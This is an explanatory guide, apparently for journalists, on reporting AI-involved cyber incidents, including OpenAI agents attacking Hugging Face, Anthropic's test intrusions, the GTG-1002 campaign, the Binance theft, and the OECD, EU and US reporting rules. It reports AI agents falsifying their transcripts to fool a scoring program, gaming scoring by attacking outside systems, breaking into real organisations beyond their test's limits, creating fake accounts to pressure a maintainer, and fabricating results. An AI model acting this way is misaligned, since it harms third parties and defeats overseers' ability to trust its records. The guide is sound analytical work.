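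A change should be marked "corrected" if the earlier description was wrong or misleading, and "updated" if it adds something nobody knew at the time. Using "updated" for both makes mistakes hard to find. Each change should carry the date of the new information, and also the date the newspaper printed the change if that was later.

### What the outside reviewers checked

OpenAI brought in the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to study how its models had behaved. Three of their staff worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Their report is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

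The summary of Hugging Face's timeline refers to "the agent", but Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They also disagreed with the first accounts of the motive. Many agents had already worked out the secret answers to their tasks but wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had got them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In a post published the same day as these findings, OpenAI still called looking up solutions "a primary driver", although it too said that most agents already had the answer. A report should give both accounts of the motive.

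The review was only partly independent. METR and Redwood took no payment, but METR (2026) disclosed that they had used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the reviewers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine, which Fortune (2026) gave as 7 to 13 July. METR gives them as 26 June to 13 July in a footnote, but adds that almost all the transcripts the reviewers read were from 7 July or later.

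Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and confirming its claims was not part of their work. Their findings can be cited for how many agents took part and why, but not as independent confirmation of the 41 servers or the four repositories, or as an answer to the charge that such disclosures serve as marketing. The outside check on OpenAI's key findings came from CrowdStrike, a security firm that OpenAI hired to validate them.

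### What "no evidence of tampering" is worth

On 16 July Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on its site). How reassuring this is depends on how likely the search was to find tampering if there had been any.

Suppose that, before the search, the probability of tampering is *p*, and that a search would detect any tampering with probability *d*. If the search finds nothing, and would never raise a false alarm, the probability of tampering becomes

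*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

With *p* at 20%, finding nothing lowers the probability of tampering to about 2% if the search would detect tampering nine times in ten, but only to about 18% if it would detect it one time in ten. The victim could announce "no evidence of tampering" after either search.

The logs largely determine *d*. Many systems record changes to a file but not who read it, so "no evidence that anyone read the file" may mean only that nobody kept a record. Companies also delete old logs to save space, and intruders sometimes delete or falsify them. In the Hugging Face case, investigators recovered only some of the agents' logs from the outside machine and decoded most, but not all, of the agents' encrypted material.

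OpenAI's transcripts have a weakness too. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record, so that it showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they saw were small, and the agents were trying to fool the scoring program, not human investigators. Still, a claim based on those transcripts is stronger if the victim's server logs support it.

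A bounded negative finding solves much of this problem by stating which records someone searched and what period they covered. An invented example for a company in Hugging Face's position might read:

"We compared every software package we published between 9 and 16 July with its source code and found no unauthorised changes. Our logs for the same period show no changes to public datasets by the attacker's accounts. We do not log who reads private datasets, so we cannot say how many the attacker opened."

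A press office would want to remove the last sentence, but it keeps readers from applying the first two to private data. The comparison of packages in the example is stronger evidence than a search of logs, because it would reveal a change even if the intruder had erased every trace of making it. Hugging Face said its packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were "verified clean", which suggests a check of this sort, but it didn't describe the method in its statement.

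Reports also need to define "tampering". By August OpenAI had reported that its agents used public datasets on Hugging Face to pass commands and store stolen files. This may be consistent with the July statement, since the agents could have created those datasets themselves. But readers who took "no tampering with public datasets" to mean that the agents wrote nothing on the public site would have been wrong.

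Some of OpenAI's negative findings have clear limits. OpenAI reported that agents had replaced a trusted piece of software in an internal store with their own version, and that it found no evidence that any other test had run the replacement. This separates a confirmed change from a possible consequence that investigators looked for and did not find. Modal, a cloud service, made a similarly narrow statement when it confirmed that its platform had not been compromised, since the agents did take over a program that one of its customers was running there.

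OpenAI said in its 28 July update that it had not identified other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack, but it also listed some lesser break-ins. A quotation that stopped at "not identified any other activity" would have wrongly suggested that OpenAI had found no other break-ins.

### Anthropic's six runs in 141,006

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the three intrusions by Claude models. In each case Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the internet accessible.

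| Line | Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Internal research model (one run) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempted | Break-in at a company that shared a name with the fictional target | Malicious software package, published for the fictional target to install | Scan of about 9,000 targets |
| Reached | The company's systems, and a database with several hundred rows of real data | 15 systems that ran the package; further systems at one security company | One company's internet-facing application |
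| Read | Number of rows not stated | Credentials | Credentials |
| Copied | Credentials | Credentials | Not stated |
| Changed | Not stated | Package added to a public registry for about an hour | Not stated |
| Damaged | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A reporter can use the many "not stated" entries as a list of questions to ask. Anthropic wrote that the model had "obtained access" to the database with several hundred rows, so the rows belong on the "reached" line. "Claude stole hundreds of customer records" would be wrong because Anthropic did not say that the model had copied the rows or that they were about customers.

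The other numbers are just as easy to misuse. The research model scanned 9,000 targets and compromised one, so "AI attacks 9,000 companies" overstates the event. The other 8,999 didn't necessarily withstand an attack, because a scan may only check whether a system responds, and the model stopped once it had concluded that the company it had broken into was real. One of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. Anthropic did not say who owned the other 14.

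Anthropic found these six runs among 141,006 that it reviewed:

6 / 141,006 ≈ 0.0043%, or about 1 run in 23,500

The rate is the share of test runs in which Anthropic's review found a break-in at a real organisation, counting only runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It isn't the chance that Claude will hack someone during ordinary use, because the tests instructed the models to break into systems and left out the usual safeguards against misuse. It also isn't a good forecast for other tests, because four of the six runs with break-ins came from a single exercise, in which the fictional company shared its name with a real company's website. Anthropic doesn't say how many times it ran that exercise. If it was 40 times, the rate for that exercise would be 10%.

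The numerator of three incidents is a minimum. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three by the next day, which is too fast for people to have read every transcript. It does not estimate how many others its search may have missed.

The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 of them, or a few per cent at most, joined the attack. Those 700 were about 58% of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board. Among the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading, more than 90% joined. Since a company or a critic could pick the rate that suits them, a report should state which group of agents its percentage refers to.

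Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the activity. The earliest incident dated from April, about three months before the review. The lack of complaints therefore did not show that the tests had harmed nobody. Two organisations are too few to estimate how often victims miss an intrusion, and Hugging Face did detect the intrusion it suffered. But these cases came to light only because Anthropic had kept transcripts and searched them, and victims of criminal intrusions can't expect that help from their attackers.

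### A failed attack on a software maintainer

AISI's own incident in July involved models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Muncaster reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026). The institute had allowed internet access to give the models the same tools as an attacker. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the models acted against real people in a small number of runs. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and had resumed most of its testing by October.

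In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means putting malicious code into software that other people install. The model submitted the code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Most of this event belongs on the "attempted" line, but the accounts the model created and the code it submitted belong on the "changed" line. The "damaged" line can include the statement that there was no harm, attributed to AISI, though any time the maintainer spent dealing with the fake accounts was a small harm. The blast radius would be everyone who might have installed the software if the maintainer had given in, which can't be estimated without knowing how widely people use it.

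The report should include the attempt even though it failed, because it is a useful warning to other maintainers, however official monitors classify the event. But a sentence like "AI attacks open-source software" should also give the outcome, as in "AI under test tried to slip malicious code into a real software project; testers report no harm". The report should also say what stopped the attack, if anyone knows. If the maintainer rejected the code, other maintainers can learn from how they spotted it. If the testers ended the run in time, the lesson is about monitoring, and other maintainers have less reason to feel safe.

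The model's own account of what it was doing is weak evidence about its intentions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A report should therefore attribute the claim "the AI thought it was only a test" to the model's written reasoning instead of stating it as the cause of the attack.

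## Reporting attacks in which criminals or states used AI

Criminals and spies who use AI can do real damage, but unlike a developer whose test has gone wrong, they don't publish an account of it, so the AI's part is often unclear. Three questions need separate answers:

| Question | Who usually has the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| What did the attack do? | The victim, in its logs and accounts |
| Who did it? | Governments and security firms that track groups of attackers |
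| What did the AI add, compared with existing tools and people? | The AI's provider has part of it, but nobody has a record of the same attack without AI |

### Anthropic's report on GTG-1002

The best-known report of this kind is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 Anthropic detected spies using Claude Code, its programming agent. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002.

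The group's operators chose to target roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They had built a program that broke each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and they told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms. Claude then scanned networks, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. People approved the move from scanning to attacking, the use of the passwords, and the choice of data to take.

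Anthropic wrote that it had "validated a handful of successful intrusions", but did not give the exact number or explain how it had validated them. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opened by saying that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations. This counted every target as breached and, if a handful means about five, gave six times the number of breaches that Anthropic had validated.

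Anthropic also disclosed that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. Claude reported having passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its work. Anyone who reconstructs the attack from Claude's transcripts has to do the same, because a claim to have an administrator's password is not evidence of access. Anthropic can see only what happened in Claude, so it needs the victim's logs, or at least a reply from the victim's server, to confirm an intrusion.

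The public evidence about who carried out the attack is limited. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the group's methods and infrastructure overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that its targets suited China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence, since many countries share a time zone and an attacker can fake a schedule. Klein said there was more evidence he could not reveal. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would choose a closely watched American model, and suggested they may have wanted to be noticed. A careful article would say that Anthropic attributes the attack to China, partly on evidence it has not published.

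### What "80 to 90%" could mean

Anthropic wrote that the AI did about 80 to 90% of "all tactical work" independently. It cited the speed of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity as evidence, but it showed no calculation and did not define a unit of work. It also put the human share at 10 to 20% of "total effort", which sounds as if it includes planning and preparation as well as tactical work.

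Two worked examples in Anthropic's report allow a rough check. In one, Claude spends 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spends 2 to 10 minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spends 2 to 6 hours emptying a database, and a person spends 5 to 20 minutes. The AI's share depends on what is counted:

| What is counted | Exploiting a flaw | Emptying a database |
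| --- | --- | --- |
| Working time | 86–99% | 86–99% |
| Steps that Anthropic lists | 14 of 16 (88%) | 9 of 11 (82%) |
| Final approvals | 0% | 0% |

The count of steps falls inside Anthropic's range, but Anthropic doesn't say it counted this way, and splitting one step into two would change the result. None of these figures includes the work people did to build the attackers' program, which Klein called the hardest part of the whole system. Including that work would lower the AI's share by an unknown amount.

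The request rate is better evidence that the attack was automated than of what percentage of the work AI did. At the attack's peak, the group sent Claude thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type them. But software can send hundreds of requests to do a job that a skilled person would do with one command.

The range is also wider than it looks. If an AI takes over a share *s* of work that people would otherwise have done, the people who remain can cover

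1 / (1 − *s*)

times as much as before. That is 5 times as much at 80% and 10 times as much at 90%, so the two ends of Anthropic's range differ by a factor of two in how far the attackers could stretch their staff. Klein estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, which fits the upper end if one operator replaced the whole team. The formula assumes that the AI's results are usable, and the time the attackers spent weeding out false ones would reduce the gain.

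### Doing the work and making a difference

An AI's share of the work in an attack is different from its added effect, which is how much more the attackers achieved than they would have without AI. Suppose one gang replaces an automatic scanner with an AI that finds the same weak points at the same speed. The AI may do 90% of the work but add nothing. Another gang uses AI only to write one convincing email in Dutch, which none of its members speak. Writing that email may be 1% of the work, but the gang would not have got in without it.

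Most of the tools in the GTG-1002 campaign were standard open-source programs for scanning networks and cracking passwords. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done anyway. They also didn't know how often people had to step in. Klein's ten-person estimate comes closest to an answer, but it is one company's judgement about labour and doesn't show whether a ten-person team would have broken into fewer organisations.

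### Indicators of compromise, and the case for keeping them private

Many security researchers complained that Anthropic's report had no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as malicious files or network addresses, that others can use to check for the same attacker. A company that finds a listed address in its logs knows that it should investigate.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said that Anthropic's report had no indicators and that the techniques it described were all off-the-shelf and already detectable by defenders. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a specialist, djnn, who listed what such reports usually contain: domain names, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools, and a description of their techniques in a standard vocabulary. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with the security firm Volexity's report on another group, published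 a month earlier. Volexity supplied indicators and had high confidence that the group used language models, but warned that no single piece of evidence could prove it. It inferred the AI's involvement from the pace and variety of the attacks and from decisions that made no sense.

Unlike Volexity, which had to work from the outside, Anthropic could read what the attackers typed. This access is the best argument for reports from AI providers, because nobody else could have described how the operators deceived Claude or which decisions they kept for themselves. Anthropic also had reasons to withhold details, since the victims had not agreed to publicity and attackers who read a public list of indicators can change their addresses. Klein said that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have agreements with it.

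Confidentiality justifies leaving out the victims' names, but not the number of confirmed intrusions or the method behind the 80 to 90% figure, since neither would identify anyone. Private sharing helps the companies that receive the indicators, but the public hasn't learned whether any of them found a match.

However, indicators would not have settled the argument over how much of the work the AI did. A matching address in a company's logs shows that the attacker was there, but not whether a person or a model chose the commands. The complaint about familiar techniques is a good reason for defenders not to panic, but old techniques can do more damage if they become easy enough to use against ten times as many targets. Some critics also questioned Anthropic's commercial motives, but the gaps in the evidence would matter whatever the motive.

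### What Anthropic added in September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. For several of the groups, it lists indicators such as network addresses, domains and Telegram groups, so it meets the critics' most practical demand for the new cases. It lists none for GTG-1002 and doesn't explain how Anthropic arrived at the figure of 80 to 90%.

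In one of the new cases, Anthropic again states AI's share of the work without explaining how it measured it. Thieves stole more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to more than 40 corporate customers of a software provider, in about 34 hours, and Anthropic says AI agents did "nearly all of the work".

Its accounts of what the attacks did are much better. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics and got into at least 14, taking an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data. Readers can calculate from these figures that at least a third of the attempts succeeded, which they couldn't do from a phrase like "a handful". A Russian espionage group stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. For that group's attacks on hotel Wi-Fi, Anthropic could point to a Microsoft report from July 2026 on the same method.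 When criminals who had broken into an energy company said they could control the charging of electric cars in customers' homes, Anthropic was careful to write that they "claimed" this.

Anthropic now tries to measure "uplift", which it defines both as the boost AI gives to an attacker's capability and as how much more harm the attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. These differ because an attacker may become far more capable and still be caught before doing any harm. Anthropic looks at speed, scale and depth, and reports breaches completed in two to three hours. It doesn't compare that time with similar breaches by people without AI, which it would need to do to show uplift.

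The 2026 cases are also evidence that more use of AI does not necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic calls autonomy and harm "separate axes" and notes that a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

### AI-made attacks that reached no known victim

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET said it had found the first known ransomware powered by AI, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. ESET had found a sample of the program, not an attack, and said it looked like a proof of concept, but many readers learned only that AI ransomware now existed. The program turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University, who had used a publicly available OpenAI model to automate much of a ransomware attack.

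PromptLock was therefore a capability demonstration that people mistook for a crime. The AI's role was real, and probably better documented than in most crimes, because the researchers had built the malware themselves. A report on newly found malware should say where the sample came from and whether anyone has seen it on a victim's computer. If no one has, the headline shouldn't call it an attack.

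Google's case from May 2026 is harder to classify, because criminals were behind it. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google announced the first "zero-day" exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before the software's makers have a fix. According to Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026), this one let an attacker bypass the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, in a widely used tool for managing computers. The criminals planned to use it widely, but Google wrote that its discovery "may have prevented that from happening".

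The headline of The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* left out both of Google's qualifications and went on to say that Google had stopped the attack before it started. The article's summary kept the word "believes". Nobody can say how many victims the attack would have had. Google thought its own Gemini was not involved but didn't identify the AI model, so no provider could check its records for the conversation. A fair version would be "Google found a working exploit for an unknown flaw, which it believes criminals wrote with AI, and knows of no mass attack that used it."

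### A $6.3 billion theft with an AI tool in the middle

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026 is the opposite case. The loss is enormous and well measured, while the AI's contribution is unclear. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's own account:

1. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on its wallets.
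2. In September, they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer, held several interviews, and sent a coding test that contained malware.
3. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers, and began emptying wallets within minutes.

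The AI tool appears only in the third step, and it belonged to the victim. A security expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* treats the theft as a warning about poorly secured workplace AI tools. Makhana Mornings' *Binance’s incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) notes that Binance's account does not establish that an autonomous AI planned or carried out the theft.

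The correct entry for the AI's added effect is "unknown", because Binance's published account doesn't establish whether the attackers needed the tool to reach the two developers. If they did, the whole theft depended on it. If they could have used ordinary malware instead, the tool may have saved them only a few hours. It would therefore be wrong to count the $6.3 billion as a loss caused by AI, or to divide it by the number of steps in the attack to estimate the AI's share.

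Reports of a theft also need to distinguish between money that has been replaced, frozen and recovered. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports Binance's statement that it had replenished 98% of the affected token assets by 31 October. By 3 November, about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted, 45% of the $6.34 billion stolen. Frozen assets have not necessarily been returned to their owner, and even if all of these had been, most of the replacement must have come from elsewhere. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses. An article that said "98% recovered" would be badly wrong, because most of the loss had moved from the customers to the company.

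*FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the FBI blamed the attack on a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. North Korea denies it. An article should include both the accusation and the denial, but neither is evidence about the AI's role.

### More attacks, same methods

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), which reports a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers were running agent programs that others had written for authorised security tests. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Alexander Martin (2026) quotes the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

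The agency said that the tools gave attackers no new capability, but also that the agent programs contributed to "an uplift in capability". The first statement is about the scanners and other tools that the agents operate, which any attacker could already get. The second is about the agents' ability to run those tools quickly, cheaply and without a break. A writer who quoted only one of these statements could make the notice sound dismissive or alarming.

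"Marked rise" is also hard to use without numbers, and the press coverage gives no count of attacks. The same reporter gave a rough baseline on 22 September in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), writing that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The notice therefore describes a recent change. Some of the rise could come from better detection, since the agency describes the agents' activity as noisy and easy to spot, and defenders now know which programs to look for. But the true number could also be higher, because the count would miss attackers who use AI quietly.

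According to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), the agency did report effects, saying that some attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later. Downtime is realized harm and a foothold is confirmed access, so a useful notice would give the number of each.

Officials can confirm an AI attack but give few details, as happened after an attack on the European Commission. The Commission detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it publicly on 19 November. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026) says this was the first time the EU had reported an attack with an AI tool. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" and said it used a publicly available tool, but he gave no other details of the AI's role and declined to name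 the tool or the attacker. Press reports identified the tool as ARTEX, a free program that uses commercial AI models to find and exploit flaws.

In *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, Martin (2026) relays a report that payroll, leave requests and other staff services were disrupted for more than ten days. The Commission had itself taken several services offline as a precaution. The disruption is still actual harm, but writing "AI shuts down EU payroll" would attribute to the attackers a shutdown that the Commission may have chosen.

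Regnier also said that investigators had found no evidence of "a data breach affecting Commission staff as a whole", according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). That wording doesn't rule out a breach affecting some staff, and the Commission said it had notified "affected individuals". Reporting that no staff data was stolen would go well beyond what Regnier said.

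### The minimum for a misuse report

A report on an attack in which criminals or states used AI should include at least:

- the number of targets, the number of confirmed intrusions, and who confirmed them
- what the attackers read, copied, changed and damaged, with the evidence for each, and any effects that came from the victim's own precautions
- who the author thinks was responsible, how confident the author is, what kind of evidence supports this, and any denial
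- how the author knows that AI was involved (a provider's records, traces in the code, or inference from the attackers' behaviour), and which model it was
- what people did, including preparation and approvals
- what existing tools could have done without AI
- indicators of compromise, or a statement of who has received them and why the public has not
- what the author had no way of seeing, such as the victim's network or the attackers' use of other AI models

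A percentage for the AI's share is optional, and most reports would be better without one. A report that does give one should define the unit, say what the total includes, explain how the author counted, and state how much of the AI's work was wrong. An invented example:

"We logged 200 separate commands in this intrusion. The AI chose 170 of them (85%) without a person's input, and people chose the other 30. We took the counts from the AI's transcripts and checked them against the victim's logs. The counts leave out the attackers' preparation, which we could not observe. Of the AI's 170 commands, 40 failed or relied on information it had made up. A standard scanner could have issued about 90 of the 170. We do not know whether the attackers would have succeeded without AI."

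Readers will take the 85% much less seriously after reading the last three sentences, so the company that calculated it may be tempted to leave those sentences out.

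## Sorting incidents from hazards under official reporting rules

A company that discovers its own AI has broken into someone else's system has to decide which authorities to tell. Most official rules base the duty to report on harm. They separate incidents, which have led to harm, from hazards, which plausibly could have, but they define the boundary differently. If a model under test gets into an outside company's system, reads some credentials and damages nothing, its classification could depend on which rules apply.

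### The OECD's definitions

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote definitions that the EU tries to follow. In the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. beSpacific, a legal research site, reprints the four kinds of harm that count:

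- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

For hazards, the deciding words are "could plausibly lead to", which techUK, a British trade association, quotes from the definition of a serious hazard.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers governments a standard set of 29 criteria for describing an event. Nobody is required to report to the OECD, and each country decides how to respond.

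On a strict reading, the test case is a hazard, because nobody was hurt and nothing stopped working. It counts as an incident only if breaking in is a harm to property, or if reading the credentials broke a law that protects people's rights.

### Is unauthorised access a harm?

The OECD also runs a public monitor that sorts news stories about AI into incidents and hazards and uses AI to write the reasons. Its entry on the three intrusions by Claude models, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, classes them as an incident on the grounds that the unauthorised access resulted in "harm to property and security breaches" and that the harm was "realized, not just potential". The OECD warns on the page against reporting its contents as the organisation's official view. A journalist who wrote "OECD finds that Claude caused harm" would be attributing to the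 OECD a judgment that a language model made from news stories.

The monitor's reasons for classifying an event as an incident vary even between entries on the same event. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classifies the attack as an incident because it "qualifies as disruption of critical infrastructure". That is hard to accept because Hugging Face is a site for sharing AI models, and getting into a system doesn't necessarily disrupt it. The entry also says that no customer data was stolen, although Hugging Face later found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. A second entry on the same attack, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), drops the infrastructure argument, treats the breach itself as the harm, and adds human or fundamental rights to the types of harm.

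The number of entries in the monitor doesn't match the number of events, because it has two entries for the one attack on Hugging Face and one entry for Anthropic's three intrusions. The labels also cover very different outcomes. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies an event in which users lost entire databases as an "incident". But the monitor does classify pure warnings separately. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) is a hazard because no harm had occurred yet.

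Unauthorised access can reasonably count as a harm in itself. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime even if the intruder changes nothing. If an intruder learns a password, the company also has to replace it and check what else the intruder did, which takes staff time.

The objection is that a legal wrong is different from a loss, and American law also distinguishes them. Prosecutors can bring a charge over unauthorized access itself, but a company that sues under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses, which can include the cost of investigating.

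An intrusion has confirmed impact if there is evidence that the attacker gained access. Nearly every intrusion that the victim learns about also causes realized harm, if only because staff spend hours responding. The monitor's label for the intrusions Anthropic reported is therefore probably right, but "harm to property" is a poor reason for it because Anthropic reported no damage.

If only the victim's costs count as harm, however, a developer could keep the harm at zero by not disclosing an intrusion the victim had missed, even while the exposed passwords stayed in use. The two organisations that Anthropic reached before publishing had not noticed the intrusions, so they had spent nothing on a response until Anthropic told them. A reporting duty works better if unauthorised access triggers it directly, whether or not anyone calls the access a harm.

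### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of several outcomes, as quoted in draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The Act's list resembles the OECD's but has stricter thresholds. Harm to health, property or the environment has to be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure has to be serious and irreversible. Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also count.

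Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to RSM, an accounting and consulting network, the deadlines in the draft guidance are 15 days in most cases, 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and 2 days for widespread violations of fundamental rights or the worst disruptions of infrastructure.

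The starting date for Article 73 needs checking. In 2025 the European Commission expected the duty to apply from August 2026, but *EU's AI Act Turns Up Heat on Autonomous Agents*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Artificial Intelligence Act - EU AI Act, gave 2 December 2027 as the date when the high-risk requirements take full effect. Either way, the test case falls outside Article 73, because a general-purpose model in a hacking test is not a high-risk system.

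Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The AI Office has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

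A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports them as 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category matters most for the test case, because a break-in can fit it without any proof of loss. Under the Act's own definition, reading a few credentials would be hard to describe as serious harm, though that could change if the model had also read people's personal data.

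A second obstacle is Article 2(8), which exempts research, testing and development of models before they go on the market. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack on Hugging Face therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe and that OpenAI has duties for it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also considers the attack reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

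The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. A developer could say that it never intended a real-world test, but the company whose passwords the model read would reasonably reply that the test became one regardless of intent.

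In the test case, a developer that has signed the code and whose model is already on the European market should report within five days. If the model has never been released, the developer can plausibly argue that it need not report at all. Release is a poor criterion for reporting, because developers often test their newest models with the safeguards off.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the report does not have to be public.

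Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. This was deliberate, since a California Legislature analysis lists, among the changes to the bill, limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

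The fourth category does not require injury or damage. It applies only if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so both "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident could fall outside this exclusion, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not to tempt models into attacking a real company. They thought the catastrophic risk condition was the hardest to meet. They also objected that the law makes reporting depend on information the report is supposed to produce, since a developer often can't tell whether deception occurred until it has investigated.

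State officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Sixteen days later, outside reviewers reported that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own records. That strengthens the argument that deception took place, although the agents were trying to fool a scoring program. It doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. The test case is far milder than the attack on Hugging Face, so a developer would almost certainly not have to report it.

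New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has to report under it yet. It uses the same four categories, as does Illinois's SB 315. Pozza, Scott and White note that New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

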